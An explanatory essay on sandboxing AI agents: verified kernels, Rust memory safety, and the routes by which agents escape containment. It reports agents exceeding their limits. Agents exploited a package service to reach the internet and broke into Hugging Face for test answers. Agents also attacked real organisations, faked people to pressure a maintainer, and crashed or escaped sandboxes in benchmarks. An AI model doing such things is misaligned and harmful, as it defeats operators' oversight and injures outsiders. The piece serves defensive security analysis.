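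The final theorem could be true but empty. In separation logic, for example, an agent might carelessly give a function this contract:

{x ↦ 5 ∗ x ↦ 5} function {any result at all}.

The ∗ requires two separate parts of memory, and the same address cannot be in both, so no state satisfies the condition on the left. The contract is therefore true of every function, even one that wipes the disk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against this with a final theorem that does not mention separation logic. To prove it, they had to show that the machine's starting state satisfies every invariant, which would be impossible if any invariant were contradictory.

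A proof can also fail to apply to the code that runs. Engineers often ask an AI to describe their code in a language such as Lean and then prove facts about the description. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of an Anthropic engineer who got 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions this way from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the AI's model and specification. The xv6 theorem avoids part of this problem because it is about the bytes that the processor executes.

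Agents take shortcuts often enough that researchers plan for it. The VeruSAGE team told its agents not to change the code or its specification, add axioms, or mark functions for the checker to skip, and gave them a tool that detects these shortcuts. Such checks work best outside the agent's control, as with the official copy of xv6 that Claude could not change.

A flaw in the proof checker is less likely but harder to notice. An agent makes a huge number of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts, so it is more likely than a person to find such a flaw by accident. An agent that wanted a weak sandbox could also search for a flaw deliberately. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since ported their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so a false step would now have to get past two different checkers. But a second checker doesn't help if the theorem is wrong. If an agent helps verify its own sandbox,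 someone else should write the final theorem and run the checkers on a machine the agent cannot reach.

### Cheap proof against cheap bug-finding

AI has made it easier both to prove software correct and to find its bugs. Bug-finding seems to have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a proof has to cover everything. AI models are also improving quickly at finding bugs. Without hints, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 logic bugs and its Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Antipov, although some of these bugs may have been in the newer models' training data.

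But proof doesn't have to be as fast as bug-finding if developers release code only after its proof is complete. The proved part of each release then meets its specification, so even a fast bug-finder can't find a violation there. Proofs only have to keep up with changes to the code. The repairs to the xv6 proof suggest that agents can do this for a small kernel, whereas some changes to seL4 took more than a year of human work.

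This does not help with large systems that have no proof yet. At the xv6 project's rate, the earlier estimate of 52,000 person-years for a Linux made of independent modules would fall to about 3,600. A large industry could manage that, but the real Linux is not made of independent modules. OpenAI's agents searched 2.8 million lines of Linux in ten days. So for the foreseeable future, finding bugs in Linux will remain faster than proving the whole system correct.

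Agents make proofs less work to write, but people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck, and the comparison on 21 bugs supports them. The 123 libraries were a favourable case because their tests already contained a usable specification. Where people do write down what the code must do, proof can find bugs that a bug-finder misses. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formally verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

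AI-written proofs are most promising for small components with a clear purpose, which is what a sandbox needs at its core. One good candidate is the assembly and boot code that seL4's proofs assume to be correct. It is about 1,540 lines, less than a quarter as long as xv6. Drivers and packet filters of a few hundred lines are also good candidates. Verifying these components would reduce m, the number of exploitable flaws outside the proof, but would not remove flaws in the hardware or in the permissions that operators grant.

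## Memory-safe languages as a cheaper partial answer

Developers can rule out many of the flaws behind kernel exploits without writing proofs by using a memory-safe language, which guarantees that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Many such languages rely on a garbage collector, which searches for unused memory while the program runs and can delay it at awkward moments. Rust instead relies mostly on compiler checks, so it can replace C in kernels and hypervisors. AWS chose it for the Nitro Isolation Engine.

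### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) explains that a value can have either several references that only read it or one that can change it. The compiler also checks that no reference outlasts the value.

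This program breaks the rule:

```rust
let mut pages = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &pages[0];
pages.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line creates a list, the second borrows its first entry, and the third adds a new entry. If the list has no room for the new entry, the program moves the list elsewhere and frees the old memory. `first` would then point to freed memory, and the fourth line would read whatever was there, an error called a use-after-free. A similar C++ program compiles and may seem to work for years. The Rust compiler rejects the third line because the fourth still uses `first`, but it accepts the program if the programmer swaps those two lines.

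The compiler often can't determine in advance whether a position lies inside a list, so Rust checks most accesses while the program runs. If the code tries to read entry 7 of a three-entry list, the program stops with an error called a panic. In a kernel, a panic may halt the whole machine, so a bug that might have allowed an escape may instead cause a crash.

The same borrowing rule prevents data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. In the earlier example, two cores each added 1 to a counter. In Rust, only one of them at a time could hold the reference that allows changes. The programmer would have to put the counter inside a lock, and only the thread holding the lock could get that reference. In C, nothing ties a lock to its data, so a programmer can forget to take the lock before using the data.

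Memory errors matter most in Linux. Use-after-free is the most common weakness in the kernel vulnerabilities used by *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), followed by null dereferences, memory leaks, and out-of-bounds reads and writes. Safe Rust prevents all of these except leaks.

### Unsafe code, and why kernels need more of it

Code inside a block marked `unsafe` may also follow raw pointers, which aren't guaranteed to be valid, and call functions written in C. The compiler still applies its usual checks to the rest of the block, but the programmer must ensure that the extra operations are correct.

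A mistake in unsafe code can break safe code elsewhere. Momeu and Sen give the example of a Rust library for SSH connections. One of its functions returns text from a buffer that belongs to a C library, which frees the buffer at the next call. An application with no unsafe code of its own can therefore read freed memory, because the Rust library's types do not encode the rule that the text is valid only until that call.

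Such mistakes are common where Rust meets C. Momeu and Sen's AI auditor searched 16 widely used Rust libraries and found 225 bugs that could cause undefined behaviour, at a median cost of under $50 per audit. It found 11 more in the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces to C code. Some of the bugs break Rust's rules without corrupting memory under current compilers.

A kernel has to perform dangerous operations itself, whereas an application can leave most of them to its libraries and the operating system. The kernel has to write to device registers at fixed addresses, swap register contents when it switches between programs, and decide which physical memory each program can use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a virtual machine monitor (VMM) can't avoid unsafe operations either, because code that controls hardware eventually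 has to use raw pointers.

Rust does not check whether these operations are right. In the SeKVM example, faulty code briefly wrote page 8 into a page table instead of page 7, which exposed another virtual machine's secret. Both are valid numbers, so the Rust compiler would accept either. It would also accept an IOMMU table that let a network card overwrite the kernel.

Some common kernel data structures are also hard to write in safe Rust. In a doubly linked list, such as the one seL4 uses for capabilities, two neighbours point to each entry. This does not fit Rust's rule that each value has one owner, so programmers usually write such lists with unsafe code.

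### Google's figures for Android

Memory errors have long caused most of the serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ systems. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) uses 70% as the industry norm. Google has concentrated on writing new Android code in memory-safe languages instead of replacing all the old code. Over six years, the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% to 24%, according to ThreatDown, and in 2025 it dropped below 20%.

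The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their falling share doesn't just reflect growth in other kinds of bugs. Shares can also make Rust look worse than it is. *RustMizan* (2026) cites studies in which memory and concurrency problems make up almost two-thirds of the reported issues in Rust programs. That share is close to the norm for C, but it doesn't measure how many issues there are.

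Vander Stoep also compares vulnerabilities per line. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. Around 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as Android's C and C++, they alone would contain about 200 vulnerabilities.

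Rust's advantage is much more certain than its exact size, which this comparison probably exaggerates. The C and C++ figure is historical, and people have had much longer to find bugs in that code. One bug is also a very small sample. But even if people have missed another 99 bugs in the Rust code, the rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

The falling totals are less reassuring about the old C and C++ code that remains, because AI can find bugs that people missed. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Android's November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of various kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

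### Vulnerabilities in Linux's Rust code

*Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Linux kernel contained over 90,000 lines of Rust, about 0.2% of the total. The kernel team catalogued the first vulnerability in this code in December 2025. In LWN's *Quotes of the week*, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman notes that it only caused a crash, and that the team catalogued 159 vulnerabilities in C code on the same day. Rust therefore accounted for about 0.6% of that day's vulnerabilities, three times its share of the code, though one day's count is weak evidence.

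The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, the part of the kernel that carries messages between Android programs. Red Hat's *Bug 2422751 (CVE-2025-68260)* (2025) describes it as a race condition in how Binder handles a list. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-51673 · Linux · Linux Kernel*, code in an unsafe block relied on an entry being either in one particular list or in none, but another thread could make that false.

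By July 2026, public databases had at least seven more entries for Rust Binder, including OSV's *CVE-2026-43434* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-23400*. The table lists all eight.

| Fault | Effect | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Race in an unsafe block | Corrupted list and crash | Red Hat |
| Empty array mistaken for another kind of object | Attempted out-of-bounds write, stopped by a check | Red Hat |
| Function called with a lock already held | Possible deadlock | NVD |
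| Pages placed in the wrong area of memory | Write access to read-only pages | Red Hat |
| Value read again after it could have changed | Rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity | OSV |
| New request left out of a spam check | Faulty spam detection | Red Hat |
| Cycle of references | Memory leak | NVD |
| Wrong offsets during clean-up on 32-bit systems | Early release of resources, possible crash | Red Hat |

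Eight vulnerabilities is slightly above the kernel's average for that much code. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) gives 2,308 vulnerabilities for the whole kernel in the first half of 2026. At that rate, an average 90,000 of the kernel's 40 million lines would have about seven in eight months.

But Binder is more exposed than most kernel code. Every app on an Android phone can send it data, whereas much of Linux consists of drivers that any given machine never loads. Binder's Rust version is also new, so a fairer test would compare it with the C version over the same period and under the same scrutiny. Early counts could also make Rust look safer than it is. Kroah-Hartman, writing as gregkh (2025) in *CVEs for experimental (rust) code*, guessed that Rust had so few CVE entries at first because the kernel used so little of it.

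Raw counts are also a poor guide to severity. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) used a language model to assess 481 kernel vulnerabilities and rated none of them an industry-wide emergency.

Only the first fault in the table is a clear case of memory corruption from an unsafe block. In the second, a check stopped the out-of-bounds write and the kernel returned an error. The same mistake in C could have overwritten eight bytes of neighbouring memory. The mistake came from a convention the Rust developers had copied from Binder's C version, so translating code into Rust can preserve its logic errors.

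The wrongly placed pages are more worrying because Red Hat warns that this flaw could help an attacker gain privileges when combined with another. The flaw in the next row of the table occurred in code that relied on certain pages being read-only, and the misplaced pages could remove that protection. OSV rates both flaws 7.8.

Kroah-Hartman expects Rust to eliminate about 80% of the kernel's vulnerabilities and leave mainly logic bugs, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026). Part of his estimate depends on a Rust type that does not exist yet. The proposed type, described in It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026), would make the kernel treat data from programs and hardware as untrusted.

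### Firecracker and Asterinas

Firecracker, AWS's virtual machine monitor for small virtual machines, is the best-known isolation software written in Rust. It runs in user mode and uses Linux's KVM hypervisor. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that a companion program, the jailer, restricts what Firecracker can do in case an attacker takes it over.

Firecracker had at least two notable flaws in 2026. One of them, in the jailer, let a user on the host overwrite files by redirecting a file path. Rust's memory rules do not cover that kind of mistake. An agent inside a virtual machine could not have exploited this flaw without first gaining access to the host's directories.

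The other was the out-of-bounds write that Anthropic reported. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker with root access inside the virtual machine could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might be able to run code on the host. The flaw affected only an optional way of connecting devices, and no AWS service was exposed. On the same day, Carlini and colleagues described an out-of-bounds write in an unsafe operation of an unnamed memory-safe VMM, which may be the same flaw. Mythos Preview found the flaw they described but could not build a working exploit for it.

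Even a perfect Firecracker would still run on Linux, a kernel written mostly in C. The agent could look for a flaw in KVM instead. If the agent did take over Firecracker, it could attack the rest of Linux if it also got past the jailer's restrictions.

*Asterinas* (2025) takes the approach further with a Rust kernel that can run Linux programs. Its developers confine unsafe code to a small framework and write the rest of the kernel in safe Rust. Unlike the separate programs on a microkernel, both parts run in privileged mode, so the compiler has to keep the safe part from corrupting the framework. Asterinas is too new for its security record to be strong evidence.

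The Rust compiler can accept programs it should reject. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) studied 30 reports of this, and some of the programs could cause memory errors without any unsafe code. Most of the bugs were as old as the language feature they affected. They mostly involve unusual combinations of features, so a programmer is unlikely to trigger one by accident. They would be much more dangerous if a kernel ran an agent's code in privileged mode just because it compiled.

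Safe Rust also allows deadlocks. If an interrupt arrives while the kernel holds a lock, and the interrupt's handler waits for the same lock, that core is stuck. *Interrupt-Aware Static Detection of Deadlocks in Rust Operating Systems* (2026) presents a way to look for such faults. In a sandbox, a deadlock could stop the agent's monitor along with everything else.

### Between ordinary C and a full proof

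The table compares the options for a new kernel or VMM.

| Approach | Cost | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| C with testing and review | Ordinary | No whole class of bug |
| Rust | Similar to C, perhaps lower | Memory errors and data races, if the unsafe code and compiler are correct |
| Rust with proofs of selected properties | Higher, depending on the properties | Also, for example, panics on any input |
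| Full functional correctness | About five times ordinary development for seL4 | Every departure from the specification |

Rust may save money on new code. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of programmers, so the difference is less likely to come from better programmers choosing Rust. Part of it may still arise because C++ changes more often involve old, complicated code.

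Rust's value for confining an agent depends heavily on how capable the agent is. In OpenAI's Linux run, 21 privilege escalations worked in the hardened kernelCTF environment. If Rust removed 80% of them, about four would remain. By the earlier formula, an agent with a 10% chance of exploiting each one would escape with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

down from 89%. With a 50% chance for each, the figure is still 94%. The 80% is a forecast about all vulnerabilities, and Rust might remove a larger share of the exploitable ones.

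Existing C code takes more work than new code because someone has to convert it to Rust. A line-by-line translation keeps C's raw pointers, so most of the result is unsafe Rust. To gain more from Rust, the translator has to work out which part of the program owns each object, which is rarely explicit in C code.

AI agents can now convert whole libraries to memory-safe languages. A talk published by the Lean project describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that never compressed anything, so the tests are still needed.

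AI can also check the places where converted code meets the remaining C. Momeu and Sen ran 24 audits of one Rust library for a total of $87. The audits produced 838 findings, and an AI judge rated only one false. But repeated audits kept finding different bugs, and 15 of 51 distinct defects that were not already public appeared in only one audit.

### From Rust to proof

Programs in safe Rust are easier to verify than programs in C because the compiler has already established some of the facts the proof needs. In C, the prover has to show that a write through one pointer doesn't change the data behind another. seL4's proof needed many invariants about which objects refer to which. The Rust compiler ensures that, in safe code, a mutable reference is the only way to reach a value while that reference is in use.

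Aeneas, a tool that translates safe Rust into Lean, takes advantage of this. Suppose a Rust function adds 1 to a 32-bit number x through such a reference. Since no other code can see x during the change, Aeneas can represent the function as ordinary mathematics:

add_one(x) = x + 1 if x < 2^32 − 1, and an error otherwise.

The proof then needs no model of memory.

A project can add proofs gradually. Suppose a hypervisor represents each free page of memory as a Rust value, and a function grant(page, guest) takes ownership of the page and gives it to a virtual machine. If the code tries to grant the same page to a second guest, it does not compile, because it no longer owns the page. But the compiler can't tell whether the first guest was the right one. For that, the programmer adds a contract:

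{page is free and guest requested it} grant(page, guest) {guest owns page, and no other page has changed owner}.

Verus can check such contracts one function at a time, so programmers can start with the functions that control isolation. Until they verify the rest, unverified code may call a verified function in a way its contract does not allow, and then the proof guarantees nothing about the result. The microkernel Atmosphere shows that this method can work for a whole kernel.

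Engineers can also add proofs to Rust code that was not written with proof in mind. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt with Aeneas after rewriting it in Rust. Klaus describes a similar project on Linux that started with the part of Rust Binder that interprets data from user programs. The team proved that for every possible input, this code returns a valid object or an error and never panics. Aeneas did not support one of the data types involved, so the team replaced it with a 40-byte array and added checks that the layout matched the kernel's.

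The theorem covers only one part of Binder, and it would still hold if the code wrongly rejected a valid input, as Rust Binder did with empty arrays. But Klaus reports that extending the method is mostly routine work. The first stage of the translation handled every language feature in the kernel's Rust code, and 27 of the 28 components that failed did so because there was no model of shared kernel functions.

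Unsafe code is harder for these tools, but proofs matter most there because, according to the Lean talk, it accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. Most programmers now write the conditions for each unsafe operation as comments, which no compiler checks. A Google team is building Anneal, a tool that lets developers state those conditions next to the code and prove in Lean that the code meets them.

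## Whether AI agents need a kernel bug to escape

Proofs and memory-safe languages remove flaws from the software that isolates an agent. The objection to verified kernels is that an agent may not need such a flaw to do harm, because it can misuse access that its operators gave it. A coding agent usually has some network access, a token that lets it change a code repository, and people who read its output and run its programs. It can misuse any of these through requests that the kernel should allow.

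Isolation still matters because every other restriction depends on it. Suppose the agent's virtual machine shares a computer with a monitor and a network filter. If the agent takes over the kernel that separates them, it can stop the monitor, rewrite the filter's rules and read any password in memory, however carefully the operator chose the agent's permissions.

### Five routes

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to hide this. Sorting them by what the agent needed to exceed those limits is more useful for judging the value of a verified kernel.

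| Route | What the agent needs | Does a verified kernel help? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or hypervisor flaw | A bug in the software that keeps programs apart | Yes, if the proof covers the build in use |
| Flaw in a permitted service | A bug in a program that the agent may send requests to | It can limit what the agent gains, but not prevent the takeover |
| Misconfiguration | A setting that allows more than the operator intended | No, because the kernel enforces the setting as it stands |
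| Excessive authority | A permission that the operator granted on purpose but that allows harm | No |
| Deceived person | Somebody who approves the agent's change, runs its code or gives it a password | No |

A verified kernel can partly limit the damage from a bug in a service, depending on how engineers build the service. For example, a service might read an agent's requests for software packages and download the packages from the internet. If one program does both jobs, a bug in the code that reads requests may give the agent access to the internet. On seL4, engineers could put the two jobs in separate components and give only the downloader a capability for the network. The agent would then also need to exploit a flaw in the downloader.

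### How agents got out in 2026

The best-documented case combines several of these routes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network so that the containers never had to contact public sites.

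The agents had been misusing this service since May. OpenAI had given them a shared login, and they used it to leave notes for one another, which required no flaw. In late June they exploited a bug in Artifactory to gain administrator rights. OpenAI closed that route on July 5 and 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Over the next five days they used further flaws and passwords that other people had left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their test questions.

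On July 9, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its container, but that was not enough to reach the internet because OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt. The agent got online only by exploiting Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory the day before.

A kernel flaw did matter later, on July 19, when agents used a publicly known Linux vulnerability to escape one of Artifactory's own containers and become root on the server beneath it. From there they spread through the connected systems, took control of a cluster of machines and obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud services. This is good evidence for the reply, because one kernel flaw let agents who controlled a single service take over much of the infrastructure around it. A kernel without that flaw would have stopped this step, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which was already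 over.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents got online without having to break anything. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. They then attacked real organisations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and one published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth that the review had missed. The company believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That supports the reply if "isolation" includes network settings, but it doesn't show that a better kernel would have helped.

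In a third case, the operators had granted internet access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agents worked in virtual machines and never tried to break out of them.

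| Incidents | Scale | What let the agents reach outsiders | Role of a kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | About 1,200 agents in the main week | Flaws in a permitted service | Helped agents spread inside OpenAI afterwards |
| Anthropic, from January 2026 | Seven runs | Misconfiguration | None |
| AISI, July 2026 | 10 of 122 runs | Authority granted on purpose | None |

The figure of 1,200, from Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the number of agents that used the unsanctioned message board, not the number that attacked Hugging Face. The attack took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

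Rates of misbehaviour varied widely between models and tests, so these numbers don't give a general rate. In AISI's exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Anthropic's first review found trouble in about one run in 23,500, but it covered many kinds of test, most of which gave the agent less reason to go out of bounds. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation in which the only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

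Impossible tasks seem to be a large part of the explanation. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Similarly, in experiments by Irregular, the security company that built the tests in Anthropic's incidents, agents with an urgent task ran into "access denied" errors and decided by themselves to attack the system that had blocked them. Babcock and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that an AI trying to pass its tests would have a reason to attack the computers running them.

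In all three cases the agents reached outsiders without a hypervisor flaw. This is weaker evidence for hypervisors than it looks, because an agent trying to finish a task will tend to use the easiest route. The incidents show which routes were easy, but little about which others would have worked. AISI's agents, for example, had no need to attack their virtual machines because they were already online.

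### Tests of escape from containers

A benchmark can test harder escape routes by closing the easier ones. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put agents in containers that each had a known weakness and told them to read a file outside. Six of the 18 tasks involved the kernel, eight involved the software or settings that create a container, and four involved the software that manages groups of containers. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped its container was still confined.

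The easiest tasks were mostly misconfigurations, and the larger models solved them reliably. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts but never at the two hardest levels. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five tries. It had 40 times the token budget, so not all of the improvement is due to the model. In each of its 14 failed attempts, the agent crashed its own sandbox, which would probably alert an operator in practice.

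The models also found four ways out that the testers had not planned. Two of these used default login details left on the surrounding virtual machine, so even specialists building a test of sandbox escape had made the sort of configuration mistake they were testing for.

Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses, so their results do not show how often a well-kept container has one. They also excluded attacks on the hypervisor and attempts to persuade people. The results do show that a capable agent will find a known kernel flaw if the operator leaves it unpatched, and that agents can now use kernel flaws as well as the easier routes. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to treat hypervisor isolation as the minimum, with a container inside it.

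After its incident, OpenAI adopted both kinds of remedy. It strengthened isolation by requiring a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment, and it reduced authority by blocking all outgoing connections at first and removing Artifactory from that environment. But Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. In July, the company had taken 11 days to notice that its agents were online.

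### Ordinary intrusions, and what follows when the easy routes close

Human attackers with AI tools also rely mainly on easy routes. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers relied on easy routes before they had these tools. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to states. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency's head, Richard Horne, says that far too many significant incidents are still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place".

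Getting the fundamentals right is hard partly because software has so many settings. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude examine 25 widely used open-source projects. Claude counted more than 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected a security control. It found 162 risky combinations that the software accepted without a warning, and in 94 of these one setting switched off a protection. In one such conflict, which had existed for 21 years, an administrator had required every client to prove its identity, but a second setting meant only to delay the check cancelled the check entirely.

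AI can also find these mistakes for defenders, so the easy routes may gradually close. Attackers would then need previously unknown flaws, which agents can already find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw. At OpenAI, agents got back online through a new flaw in the same service one day after the cyber tests resumed. They did not need to attack the hypervisor, because the service still had bugs. Removing the service altogether would leave an agent with fewer options and make the hypervisor a more attractive target. During OpenAI's search of Linux in October, an agent had already found a flaw in QEMU while trying to do something else.

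A simple formula shows how the value of a verified kernel depends on the other routes. Let k be the chance that an agent gets out through a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor, and r the chance that it gets out, or does equivalent harm, by any other route. If the two are independent,

chance of harm = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − r).

A perfect kernel makes k zero, which lowers the total by k(1 − r). The table gives the chance of harm before and after, for made-up values of k and r.

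| Other routes | Weaker agent, k = 5% | Stronger agent, k = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly open, r = 60% | 62%, falling to 60% | 80%, falling to 60% |
| Mostly closed, r = 5% | 10%, falling to 5% | 53%, falling to 5% |

The perfect kernel removes about nine-tenths of the risk when the other routes are closed and the agent is stronger, but makes almost no difference when those routes are open and the agent is weaker. The incidents of 2026 mostly resemble the upper row. However, a low value of k is hard to defend for a sandbox that relies on an ordinary Linux kernel after OpenAI's 948 privilege escalations. Operators who close the other routes should therefore expect the kernel to matter much more than it has so far.

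### A coding agent with a token and a package mirror

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The agent works in a Linux virtual machine. It has a token that lets it change any of the company's 50 repositories, and it can install libraries from a package mirror, an internal server that downloads packages from the internet on request. When the agent submits a change, a build server compiles and tests it, and a developer decides whether to accept it.

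Now assume that isolation is perfect. The hypervisor, the hardware and the filter on the agent's network traffic have no exploitable flaws, and the operator has configured them correctly. The company can then rely on the following:

- The agent cannot read or change the memory of the hypervisor or of any other virtual machine.
- It can connect only to the repositories and the mirror.
- A monitor outside the virtual machine keeps running and keeps an accurate record of the agent's traffic.
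- The operator can stop the virtual machine at any time.

These are valuable guarantees, but the agent can still do a great deal of harm.

| What the agent can use | Harm without an escape | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Copy or alter code in all 50 repositories | Access to one branch of one repository, without the power to accept changes |
| The mirror | Take over the mirror and use its internet connection | A read-only mirror with no outgoing connections |
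| The build server | Run code with the server's passwords and network access | Builds in a second sandbox that has neither |
| The developer | Get approval for a change that hides a flaw | Small changes, and a second reviewer for sensitive code |

The mirror repeats the OpenAI case. The permitted connections form a chain:

agent → mirror → internet.

Perfect isolation prevents the agent from connecting directly to the internet, but an agent that exploits a bug to take control of the package mirror can use the mirror's connection. Removing that connection is easier than removing every bug from the mirror. A separate machine can fetch approved packages once a day and copy them to the mirror, without taking any requests from the agent. An agent that takes over the mirror then has no route to the internet, though it could still tamper with packages that other machines install. To prevent this,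 each agent should have its own mirror, or the mirror should have read-only access to its files.

The token shows how narrow permissions and isolation depend on each other. The company can give the token to a small program outside the agent's virtual machine. That program accepts only requests to submit a change to the billing program's branch, and uses the token to carry them out. The agent never has the token, so it can't copy it or use it on the other 49 repositories. But this works only if the hypervisor prevents the agent from reading the small program's memory. With a flawed hypervisor, the agent could steal the token and bypass the restriction to one branch.

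The build server needs its own sandbox for the same reason. It runs whatever the agent wrote, usually before anyone has read it. If the server holds the passwords for the company's live systems, the agent can get them by submitting a program that reads them, and the hypervisor under the agent's own virtual machine does nothing to prevent this.

### The same agent with no network and one output

The company could give the agent much less access by removing the virtual machine's network connection. The operator would copy the billing program and every library it needs into the machine beforehand. When the agent finished, the operator would take out one text file with the proposed change, and a developer would read it before anyone compiled or ran it.

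With perfect isolation, the agent now cannot affect anything outside its virtual machine until somebody acts on that file, except by sending signals through timing channels. The agent has no token to misuse and no mirror or build server to attack. The developer may still accept a harmful change because it looks harmless.

Review is a barrier with a known weakness, so the operator's response to a failed attempt matters. Suppose a developer overlooks a hidden flaw 2% of the time. If the agent submits 100 harmful changes and the company merely rejects the ones it catches, the chance that at least one gets through is

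1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If the company stops using the agent the first time it catches a harmful change, the agent's chance of succeeding is only 2%, because its first attempt either succeeds or ends the arrangement. In practice, a developer may be unable to tell sabotage from an honest mistake, and a company that dismissed its agent after every mistake would get little work done. The true figure would be somewhere in between. In AISI's case, the maintainer caught the malicious code, but the institute acknowledges that the outcome in several cases was close and depended on people being vigilant.

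The operator can make deception harder by limiting what the agent may output. An agent that may answer only yes or no can do very little to persuade anyone or to hide a program in its answers, but it is also little use for fixing a billing program, as Chalmers's remark about leakproof systems implies.

A verified kernel matters far more when the agent has no network than in the previous arrangement. The hypervisor is then nearly all that keeps the agent in, and breaking it would give the agent access to everything the host can reach. An agent that already has a broad token and a route to the internet gains relatively little from the same break. Today's verified systems are also better suited to running an agent without a network, because a virtual machine with no network card needs fewer of the unproved drivers and no trusted filter.

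Besides being less convenient, it can leave the agent with a task it cannot complete if the operator forgets a library. OpenAI's agents began probing Artifactory in May when a task depended on files they could not reach. Operators should check that the task is possible with what they supply and accept "this cannot be done" as an answer.
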